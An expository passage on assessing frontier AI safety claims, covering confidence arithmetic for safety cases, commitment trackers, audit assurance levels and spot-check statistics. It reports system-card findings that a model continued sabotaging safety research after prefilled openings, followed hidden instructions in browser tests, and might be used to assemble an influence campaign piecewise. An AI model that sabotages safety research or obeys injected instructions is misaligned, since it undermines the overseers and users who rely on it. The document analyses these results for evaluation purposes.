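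*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same reasoning to a fragment of a published safety case on cyberattacks. The fragment claims that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It has seven components, and 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% in each. With lower, invented figures, such as 60% confidence that the monitoring catches every new attack within a day, multiplying gives only 20% for the fragment, and the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of zero. (The paper treats the sum of doubts as exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two components can be false together.)

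For Model M, 54% is the chance that all twelve parts are true, not the chance that M is safe. If the developer answers one complaint on the eleventh working day, part 10 is false, but perhaps nobody gets hurt. The release claim also depends on the residual claim that the twelve parts are enough. If the auditor is 95% confident in that too, the chance that all thirteen claims are true falls to 51% if they are independent, and the lower limit falls to 35%.

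Multiplying also gives shorter lists a higher product. A developer that deleted parts 10 to 12 would raise it from 54% to 63% without changing anything about M. The doubt about those parts would move into the residual claim, where it is harder to see.

### When parts share a cause of failure

Parts of a safety case are rarely independent. In the cyber example, the same staff, budget and research might support the monitoring, the revision of the safety case and the shutdown. For Model M, one outside tester supplies the evidence for parts 5, 8 and 12.

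Suppose each of the twelve parts has a 5% chance of being false. Of that, 3% is the chance that the developer has falsified its records and all twelve parts are false, and the rest is independent for each part. The chance that every part is true is then 76%, compared with 54% if all the doubt were independent, because many of the failures happen together. But finding one false part is much more alarming, because there is then at least a 60% chance that all of them are false.

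When safeguards back each other up, a shared cause of failure can only raise the chance that they all fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten layers of protection, each with a 10% chance of failing. Any one layer is enough to prevent disaster. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. One of the conditions is that developers won't accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. The analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the methods would fail together.

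Parts 5 and 8 of the Model M example partly back each other up, because an attacker needs both a model that knows about weapons and a filter that lets the request through. But a tester who knew too little about weapons could wrongly pass both the model and the filter.

Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, originally had two rules for combining confidence: multiply the confidences, or add up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, and they take little account of how the argument works. The two engineers now choose a rule according to why a claim has several parts:

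- *Every part is necessary.* The old rules still apply. In the cyber example, the developer has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down, all in time.
- *The parts address the same concern in different ways.* The doubts multiply. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and a separate analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. This assumes that the two methods fail independently. An assessor who is only 90% confident of that ends up just under 90% confident overall.
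- *Each part covers a separate share of the risk.* The right figure is an average, weighted by those shares. With 60% of the risk in a part that has 90% confidence, 30% in one that has 95%, and 10% in one that has 80%, the average is 90.5%.

Model M's list mixes these types, so no single rule fits all of it. Someone would first have to group the parts by what they do.

In Assurance 2.0, the calculation comes last. Reviewers first check the logic and search for defeaters, which they can do by writing a "countercase", a full argument that the top claim is false. Some doubts always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby require someone to examine each one and consciously decide to accept it. Reviewers also have to consider the number of minor doubts, because hundreds of them may matter even if each one is negligible.

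Bloomfield and Rushby give one example in favour of using numerical probabilities and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. The probabilities in a safety case are mostly judgements, so they are probably most useful for showing which doubts matter most. A figure of 54% is too rough a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

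### Averages, minimums and profiles

Scores are easier to combine than probabilities, but they are also easier to combine badly. If a developer scores 100 on data, testing and remedies but 0 on safeguards, its average is 75, the same as that of a developer that scores 75 on all four. The average doesn't show that the first developer has no safeguards.

| Rule | Result for 100, 100, 100 and 0 | When it suits | How it can mislead |
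|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | Each part covers a separate share of the risk, and the weights match the shares | A high score on one part hides a failure on another |
| Minimum | 0 | Failure on any part would be unacceptable | It gives no credit for improving the other parts |
| Profile | All four scores | Readers have different concerns | Readers have to combine the scores themselves, or rely on someone's headline |

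Using the lowest part score as the overall score fits NIST's warning that a system is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. However, it requires a common scale, and it is hard to establish that a score of 60 for data is worse than a score of 70 for weapons safeguards. It is also too favourable when the scores are probabilities. If twelve parts each have a 95% chance of holding, the lowest score is 95%, but that is the upper limit on the chance that all twelve hold.

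A profile is the safest default because readers can calculate the other two figures from it, but not the other way round. Before seeing the results, developers can also set a minimum score for each part whose failure would be unacceptable. They could then release a model with a mediocre score for reply times, but not one without a working filter.

### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 card

A long system card is a kind of profile, but most people read only its headline. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while US export controls had taken both models offline. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the card reported declines in safety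 "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It names three declines in Mythos 5, which was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, worse at resisting hidden instructions, and worse at handling self-harm.

Anthropic's launch announcement had described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That statement rests on an automated audit, which averages scores over about 2,900 investigations. The three declines come from other tests, so the headline could be accurate and still leave them out. The card gives these figures, where Mythos Preview is the restricted model that came before Mythos 5:

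| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on sabotaging safety research after testers have written the first steps for it | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Follows hidden instructions within 100 attempts, on an outside benchmark | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Follows hidden instructions in a web browser, per attempt, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Replies appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without the app's standing instructions | 54% | 70% | 61% |

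Simula's "seven times" is the ratio of 14% to 2%, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It applies only to tests that opened with text, written by the testers, in which the model was already sabotaging the research. Without that opening, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research in the institute's tests. The institute called the increase "noteworthy" but was unsure what it meant for real use. Anthropic listed the tendency among its key findings but did not consider it "fully novel or actively dangerous". Simula's summary left out the condition, which made the finding sound worse than it was. Developers' headlines can also distort findings by making them sound better.

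The criticism is more convincing on hidden instructions. The card's executive summary included the record result on the outside benchmark and described the coding and computer-use results as between those of the two older models. It left out the browser tests, where Mythos 5 did worse than both older models with the safeguards then in use. Later in the card, Anthropic reported that updated safeguards had stopped every attack in the browser tests and that it planned to deploy them.

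The word "quietly" seems unfair on self-harm, because the executive summary mentions "some regressions". Part of the decline may be chance, since the margins of error for the three models are 10 to 14 percentage points. Fable 5's rate rose from 58% to 96% with the standing instructions in Anthropic's own app, where Opus 4.8's rate was 85%.

Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and said Anthropic gave more information than its competitors on some subjects. Executive summaries could help by giving both the best and worst results for each part, along with the test conditions.

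### Four abstraction errors

Even a fair summary of accurate results can support the wrong conclusion about a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an *abstraction error* and describe four kinds. The error is to treat a partial or simplified object, such as one component, as enough to judge the whole.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also have research models, early versions for partners, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, a good result for Fable 5's cyber filters would not apply to Mythos 5, which runs without them.

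*Configuration drift* occurs when the settings in use differ from those audited. This is a constant risk for Fable, whose safeguards change often. The new safeguards performed better in the browser tests, but a change for the worse would also make an audit report outdated.

A third error is to assume that parts that are safe separately are also safe together. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the pieces of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier answers already added up to. If the user had asked each question in a new conversation, the model might not have been able to connect them. The user could then have assembled the campaign from answers that each passed a test for harmful content.

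The last error is judging a company's security by its product. A public service may have strong log-in checks, usage limits and monitoring for abuse even if the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. If a thief copied Model M's weights, parts 7 and 8 would still be true of the public service, but its filter would not protect anyone from the thief.

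A longer list of parts can reduce these errors. The developer could add a claim that lists every version of M in use, inside and outside the company, and another that the tested settings match the live ones. But someone has to notice that these claims are missing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit, examining its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is easiest to inspect instead of what carries the most risk. Splitting a claim into checkable parts could strengthen that temptation.

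### The case for judging the whole system

Some critics would go further and reject splitting as a way of judging safety. They argue that safety belongs to a whole system in use, including its users and the organisation that runs it. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is well known for this view, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of an AI model.

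For example, a test might confirm that a robot stops within a fraction of a second when someone presses a button. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is balancing or holding a load. The claim about the stop button would be true, but the robot might still injure someone. The survey also notes that a stable control system may accurately carry out an unsafe instruction, and that verified components can fail when combined because their assumptions are incompatible.

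A second, practical argument is that the people who decide on a release have to say yes or no, and twelve separate verdicts don't settle that choice, especially when some are favourable and others aren't. If each department is responsible only for its own part, there may also be nobody responsible for the overall decision.

Both arguments are sound, but they don't show that the parts are useless. If an auditor finds that M's filter misses half of all harmful requests, that is a good reason to delay the release, whatever anyone thinks of the system as a whole. Splitting is better at finding reasons to reject a safety claim than at proving one. A developer that wants to assert safety should therefore argue for a separate claim about the whole system, with its own evidence, and name the person who made the judgement. An invented example for Model M:

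> Until 1 September 2027, public use of version 1.2 will contribute to fewer than ten deaths or serious injuries. The chief executive made this judgement after a one-month trial with 10,000 people, who used the same app, filter and settings that the public will get. The trial found no death or serious injury that M had contributed to. An outside team that could attack by any route did not obtain help with weapons or a copy of the weights. A second team made the strongest case it could that M is unsafe, and its report is public.

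The claim states an amount of risk instead of promising that there is none. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes these two strategies. A developer can make an absolute claim that readers will be less confident in, or a limited one that it can support better. The countercase comes from Assurance 2.0. The trial tests the components together.

The trial is still far too small to support the claim. With no injuries among 10,000 people, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 injuries among ten million users. The trial also lasts one month, while the claim covers six. The developer has to fill these gaps by reasoning about how injuries could happen, and that reasoning depends on the same kinds of component claims as before.

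Harms that nobody has thought of are even harder to assess. The published cyber case relied on monitoring to catch new types of attack after release. If reviewers doubt the monitoring, they have to estimate the risk of attacks that nobody can yet describe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds no convincing way to do this and suggests putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

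A claim about the whole system can expire, as claims about safeguards do. No test can settle whether releasing Model M is acceptable if it causes fewer than ten deaths or serious injuries, or whether its developer should make that decision.

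## How commitment trackers score bundled promises

Several groups outside the AI industry publish scores for how well companies keep their safety promises. These *commitment trackers* split each promise into *indicators*, yes-or-no or graded questions about one part of the promise, and ask the same questions about many companies. They have far less access than an auditor and work mostly from documents that companies publish, plus whatever companies choose to tell them. Their results therefore show how much can be checked by splitting promises when the evidence is mostly public.

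### The White House commitments as 30 questions

The most detailed example concerns the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page text didn't define what would count as keeping any of the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no indicator.

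| Commitment | Indicators | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 | Outside experts attack the model |
| Information sharing | 4 | The company shares information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | It has a programme to detect insider threats |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | It offers bounties, contests or prizes |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | It marks AI-generated images |
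| Public reporting | 7 | It reports its model's limitations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | It protects children |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | It supports training for students and workers |

The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it had met the indicator, and 0 if they didn't. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, and used nothing published after 31 December 2024. They gathered each company's main documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more.

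The mean score was 53.3%, although the company scores printed in the paper average 52.5%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Its members may behave better than other companies, or people may just write more about what they do.

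Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit these scores.)

Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total, so the wording of the White House text determines how much each commitment contributes. Public reporting yielded seven indicators and makes up 23% of the score, while weight security makes up 10%, so a company could gain more by describing its model thoroughly than by fully protecting the model's weights from theft.

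### What the indicators exposed

Splitting a commitment was most useful when companies treated its parts very differently. The average score on information sharing, about 53%, obscured a large difference between indicators. All 16 companies satisfied the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the one on sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

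The researchers also used the indicators to reject companies' own accounts. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited that material under public reporting, but counted only non-public sharing toward the information-sharing promise. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point because it didn't say the bounty covered its AI systems.

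Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, and 14 companies got full marks. Half of the 16 companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, so many of these points went to firms with nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%. That is still the best result for any commitment, but it includes a zero for Apple, which is easy to miss in the overall figure.

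Some of the phrases stayed vague even after the researchers had separated them. "Protect children" might mean stopping a model from generating abuse material or supervising how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do either without the other. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

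That rule is consistent, but it changes the question to "Has the company done anything to protect children?" A tracker could use a narrower indicator, such as whether the company publishes how many reports of AI-generated abuse material it sent to the authorities in the past year. That would cover less of what people mean by protecting children, so the tracker would need several such indicators. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

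### How often two scorers agreed

In a good split, two people who assess the same evidence separately reach the same verdict. Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator separately, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement. But two people who answered at random would also agree on many questions, and a standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

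κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The paper doesn't report kappa, so what follows is a rough estimate that isn't the researchers' own. Suppose each scorer said yes 53% of the time, as in the final scores. By chance they would agree in 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2%, of cases. That gives:

κ ≈ (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The assumed yes rate matters little, since a rate of 40% or 60% would give 0.49. On one widely used scale, this is "moderate" agreement, and only values above 0.6 are "substantial".

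The scorers disagreed on 117 scores, about seven for each company. All four researchers then discussed these cases until they agreed, writing more specific criteria as they went. The final scores are probably better than the first ones, but the study didn't test whether a second team using the finished criteria would reach the same results. OpenAI leads Apple by 21 indicators but leads Anthropic by only one, which is too small a difference to mean much.

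Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with the reason and sources for each, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

### Three trackers that score different things

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures what developers disclose about their main models, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades safety practice more broadly, including test results and protection for whistleblowers.

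The third tracker covers a single set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all 16 when the deadline passed.

| | Transparency index | Safety index | Seoul tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | 13 developers, each through one flagship model, on 100 indicators | Nine companies, on 37 indicators in six domains | 16 signatories, on five components of the pledge |
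| Evidence accepted | Reports on each model, written by the company or by the index team | Company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Published policies, and evidence that companies follow them where there is any |
| Aggregation | A total out of 100 | Experts grade each domain without fixed weights; the index averages their grades, then averages the domains | One letter grade for each company |
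| Results | December 2025: mean 41, with IBM highest | July 2026: Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | February 2025: Anthropic highest with B-, six companies with F, and ten that missed at least one component |

A company's rank depends heavily on which index a reader consults. IBM leads the transparency index but isn't in the safety index. Anthropic leads the safety index, whose panel praised the company's transparency. But Anthropic was one of six companies that didn't write a report for the transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

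Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the mean score on the transparency index fell from 58 to 41 in a year. But the index team had also made several indicators stricter and added four companies. The new companies can't explain the whole drop, because they would have needed to average about 3 to bring the mean down to 41 if the nine returning companies had still averaged 58. The rest could be due to greater secrecy or the stricter indicators, and the mean alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

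The safety index's questions are more stable, with 35 of the 37 carried over from the previous edition. But its seven reviewers each decide how much weight to give each indicator, not all of them grade every domain, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers can see the evidence but can't work out how the reviewers turned it into a grade. The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Averaging the domain scores can also hide a failure in one domain.

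None of the three trackers had an auditor's access, though an earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), had allowed for it. In it, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung set out seven criteria and 21 indicators for judging a framework, with grades from A to F. They suggested applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

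Later scoring of frameworks suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting practices their peers already use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which is therefore about 18%. It also found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

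### Not done, not disclosed or not applicable

A zero from a tracker looks like a broken promise, but it can have other causes.

| What is true of the company | Its score in the White House study |
|---|---|
| It didn't do what it promised | 0 |
| It did, but published nothing to show it | 0 |
| The promise doesn't fit its business | 1 for watermarking, 0 for weight security |

The last row is the oddest because a company that makes no images got full marks for watermarking them, while a company that largely doesn't develop models got nothing for protecting model weights. Either treatment distorts the total. Five companies scored 11 out of 30. If one of them had earned all four watermarking points because it had nothing to watermark, excluding those indicators would leave it with seven out of 26, and its score would drop from 37% to 27%.

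Wang and colleagues recommend fixing this by writing promises for a particular company or kind of business. The White House did so in 2024 for commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. A tracker that scores a promise written for all companies can still mark an indicator "not applicable" and leave it out of the total.

Undisclosed practices are harder to score. Companies published adequate evidence for 17% of the weight security indicators, but they could have satisfied anywhere from 17% to 100%, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the other companies left their weights unprotected or just didn't disclose their protections. Companies also have good reason to keep security details private.

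Wang and colleagues defend counting silence as zero because the companies made these promises publicly, drew wide attention for them, and say they support transparency. They add that for each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company had satisfied it from public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal. These are good reasons to publish the zeros but not to read them as broken promises, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Silence on that commitment's seven indicators is a breach, but on the other 23 it means only that the company hasn't shown it kept its promise.

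A survey can sometimes show whether a company lacks a policy or just hasn't published it. The Future of Life Institute sent nine companies 35 questions in April 2026. From OpenAI's answers, it recorded that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Without the survey, a tracker could have said only that it had found no such policy. But four of the companies didn't reply, including xAI, which had replied for earlier editions. The institute also can't check the answers it gets. It says that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

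The institute's evidence sheets distinguish some of these cases. For a voluntary reporting scheme run by the G7 countries, for example, they record "no submission" for Meta, xAI and Mistral, and note that the three Chinese companies aren't based in a G7 country. The grades lose such distinctions. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but hadn't published a framework two years later, got an F for safety frameworks, and so did DeepSeek, which never signed. Z.ai, which signed but didn't publish, got a D-, as did Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign.

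Those grades may be fair, because the institute grades against an absolute standard, and never having promised a framework doesn't make a company without one any safer. But readers who want to know which companies keep their promises have to check the evidence sheets.

### Whether scores reward paperwork

If trackers score documents, a company can raise its score by publishing more of them and changing nothing else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but see it as an advantage of their method. They argue that comparisons are fairer because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But a careful company with a small communications team may then score lower than a careless one with a large team.

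The safety index has an indicator for whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another covers whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. This second indicator concerns a company's opinions, so a company could fail it while keeping every promise it had made.

Promises about documents are especially easy to keep in name only. Meta's early 2025 framework offered protection for its models as far as was "commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much protection is required. A tracker that checked only whether Meta had published a framework would have to mark the promise as kept. The Midas Project also assessed the content, and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those with the best grades.

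Trackers have two main replies. The first is that outsiders can hold a company to a policy only if the company has written it down. Wang and colleagues point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments, but critics can use it to decide what to check.

The other reply is that scoring prompts companies to disclose information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025 that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. The transparency index published that month included reports that seven companies had written themselves. Some of this information might have come out anyway, as new laws in California and the EU began to require it, so it's hard to say how much credit the trackers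 deserve.

There is less evidence that scores change conduct. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study's author reviewed internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy material. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the index led companies to treat users better.

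A tracker can also include evidence that companies don't write themselves. The safety index's current harms domain uses outside benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. Its reviewers may also compare a company's conduct with its policy, which the White House study didn't do. For example, they thought Meta had a reasonable written policy on whistleblowing but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The drawback is that the grade then depends on the reviewers' judgement about how to weigh conduct against policy.

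Even with this broader evidence, the index's grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Evidence collection for the index also ended six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5, so a customer can't use Anthropic's C+ to check the claim that Fable 5 is safe for general use.

### Promises that companies rewrite

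A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. By July, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges of this kind, sometimes by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

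The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost", and the first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse its own changes. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that domain. The reviewers may have marked it down for the change and up for something else, but nobody outside the panel can tell, because their individual grades are confidential and there are no fixed weights. The same edition also records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own account. That record can be accurate even if the reviewers' criticism is right, because a company can fully implement a policy after removing its hardest part.

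The White House study avoided this problem by using the text that companies had signed, which they couldn't edit. Wang and colleagues still had to choose between versions, because the White House had changed the scope. In July 2023 the commitments applied to models more powerful than any then released. By September they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under the first wording, a company that trailed its rivals might have had no models covered by the promises. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model. This rule is simple, but it may hold some early signatories to more than they signed.

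The governments of Britain and South Korea published the text of the Seoul commitments, so no company can quietly amend the promise to have a framework. But each company writes its own framework, including the thresholds, and can revise it whenever it likes. A tracker that checks only whether a company has published a framework will miss any later weakening of it.

To catch one, a tracker has to score the company against the old text as well as the new. Take part 12 of the Model M example, in which the developer promises to suspend public access if its filter blocks fewer than 80% of harmful requests. Suppose that in May 2027 the developer lowers the trigger to 70%, and in June an outside tester measures 75%. The service stays up. A tracker that reads only the current policy would report a kept promise, and one that reads only the original would report a broken one. An entry like this would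 be more accurate:

> On 1 March 2027, the developer promised to suspend access if the result fell below 80%. On 3 May, it lowered the threshold to 70% and gave no reason. The result on 10 June was 75%, and access continued. The verdict is that the developer kept the amended promise but would have broken the original.

The dates show whether the developer moved the trigger before or after it had reason to expect a bad result. A change in May looks worse if the developer's own test results had already fallen to 76% in April, but only someone with access to its records could find that out. The reason for the change matters too. The developer may have learned that the old test was faulty, and a tracker that treated every amendment as a retreat would penalize companies for correcting their mistakes.

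## How auditors and certifiers report on bundled claims

Auditors can see records that commitment trackers can't, such as test logs, contracts and internal messages. They then publish an *opinion* on named claims over a named period, with a stated level of confidence. A customer who sees only a badge such as "independently audited" can't tell which claims the auditor examined, for what period, or how confident the auditor was.

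Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, for example that a company's accounts are fair in every important respect. For *limited assurance*, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. An auditor can also state a conclusion with an exception for one item, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence.

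An invented opinion on Model M might read:

> From 1 to 31 March 2027 we examined parts 7 and 9 of the claim that Model M is safe to release. In our opinion on part 7, every public request in that period passed through the filter. For part 9 we relied on the developer's own access list, and found nothing to suggest that more than 25 employees could copy the weights. We give no opinion on the other ten parts, or on whether M is safe.

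The developer could truthfully print "independently audited" under its launch announcement on the strength of this.

Some reports already have limits of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March and adds that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

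### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of leading developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | What auditors see | Reliance on the company's word | A conclusion they could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of the model, filters on and off, and a little non-public information | Heavy | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
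| AAL-2, moderate | Months with part of the internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | Company documents are a starting point, but conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditors gathered | They reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Years with all the internals and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Slight, though auditors assume that the monitoring works | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
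| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | None; the methods allow for deliberate cheating | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if it tried to evade them |

When they wrote, only AAL-1 was feasible, and a few recent assessments had reached it. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They also gave cost estimates, which they call very uncertain: $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

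The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes, and at AAL-2 they can also catch careless practice and cherry-picked results. But at both levels they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they would probably miss a hidden training run. People who already distrust a developer therefore learn less from an AAL-2 opinion than the developer's customers do.

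The levels describe how confident an auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. However, Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before the report comes out, so published findings will tend to be favourable. Using "AAL-3" on a product page as a mark of quality would misrepresent what the level means.

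### How much a spot check proves

An AAL-2 audit relies on samples, and small samples often miss rare errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how often. The paper covers summaries and other documents that AI systems generate, but the calculation applies to any list of claims.

Suppose a safety report makes 40 claims, two of which are false, and an auditor checks *b* of them at random. The chance that the auditor misses both false claims is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the 38 true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all 40. This simplifies to:

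P(miss both) = (40 − *b*)(39 − *b*) ÷ (40 × 39)

With five checks, the chance of missing both false claims is 35 × 34 ÷ 1,560, or about 76%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs to check 31 claims, more than three-quarters of the report, since with 30 checks the chance of missing both is still 5.8%.

Readers want to know how much to trust a report that has passed. Suppose they thought beforehand that it was equally likely to contain no false claims or two. A pass on five checks should raise their confidence that it contains no false claims from 50% to only 57%, while a pass on 31 checks should raise it to 96%.

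An auditor who checks a fixed number of claims is more likely to miss the false ones in a longer document. If two claims are false and the auditor checks five at random, the auditor misses both 22% of the time in a list of ten claims and 88% of the time in a list of 80. A developer could therefore improve its chance of passing by adding true but trivial claims. Splitting the true claims more finely while leaving the false ones whole has the same effect.

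Bańka and Chudziak assume that checks are never wrong and that all claims matter equally. Auditors of safety claims can improve on random sampling by checking every claim whose failure would be serious and sampling only the rest. The auditor has to choose which claims to check, because a developer would know which ones to steer the auditor away from.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 some evaluators began working inside the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like" access, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms of publication.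 Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

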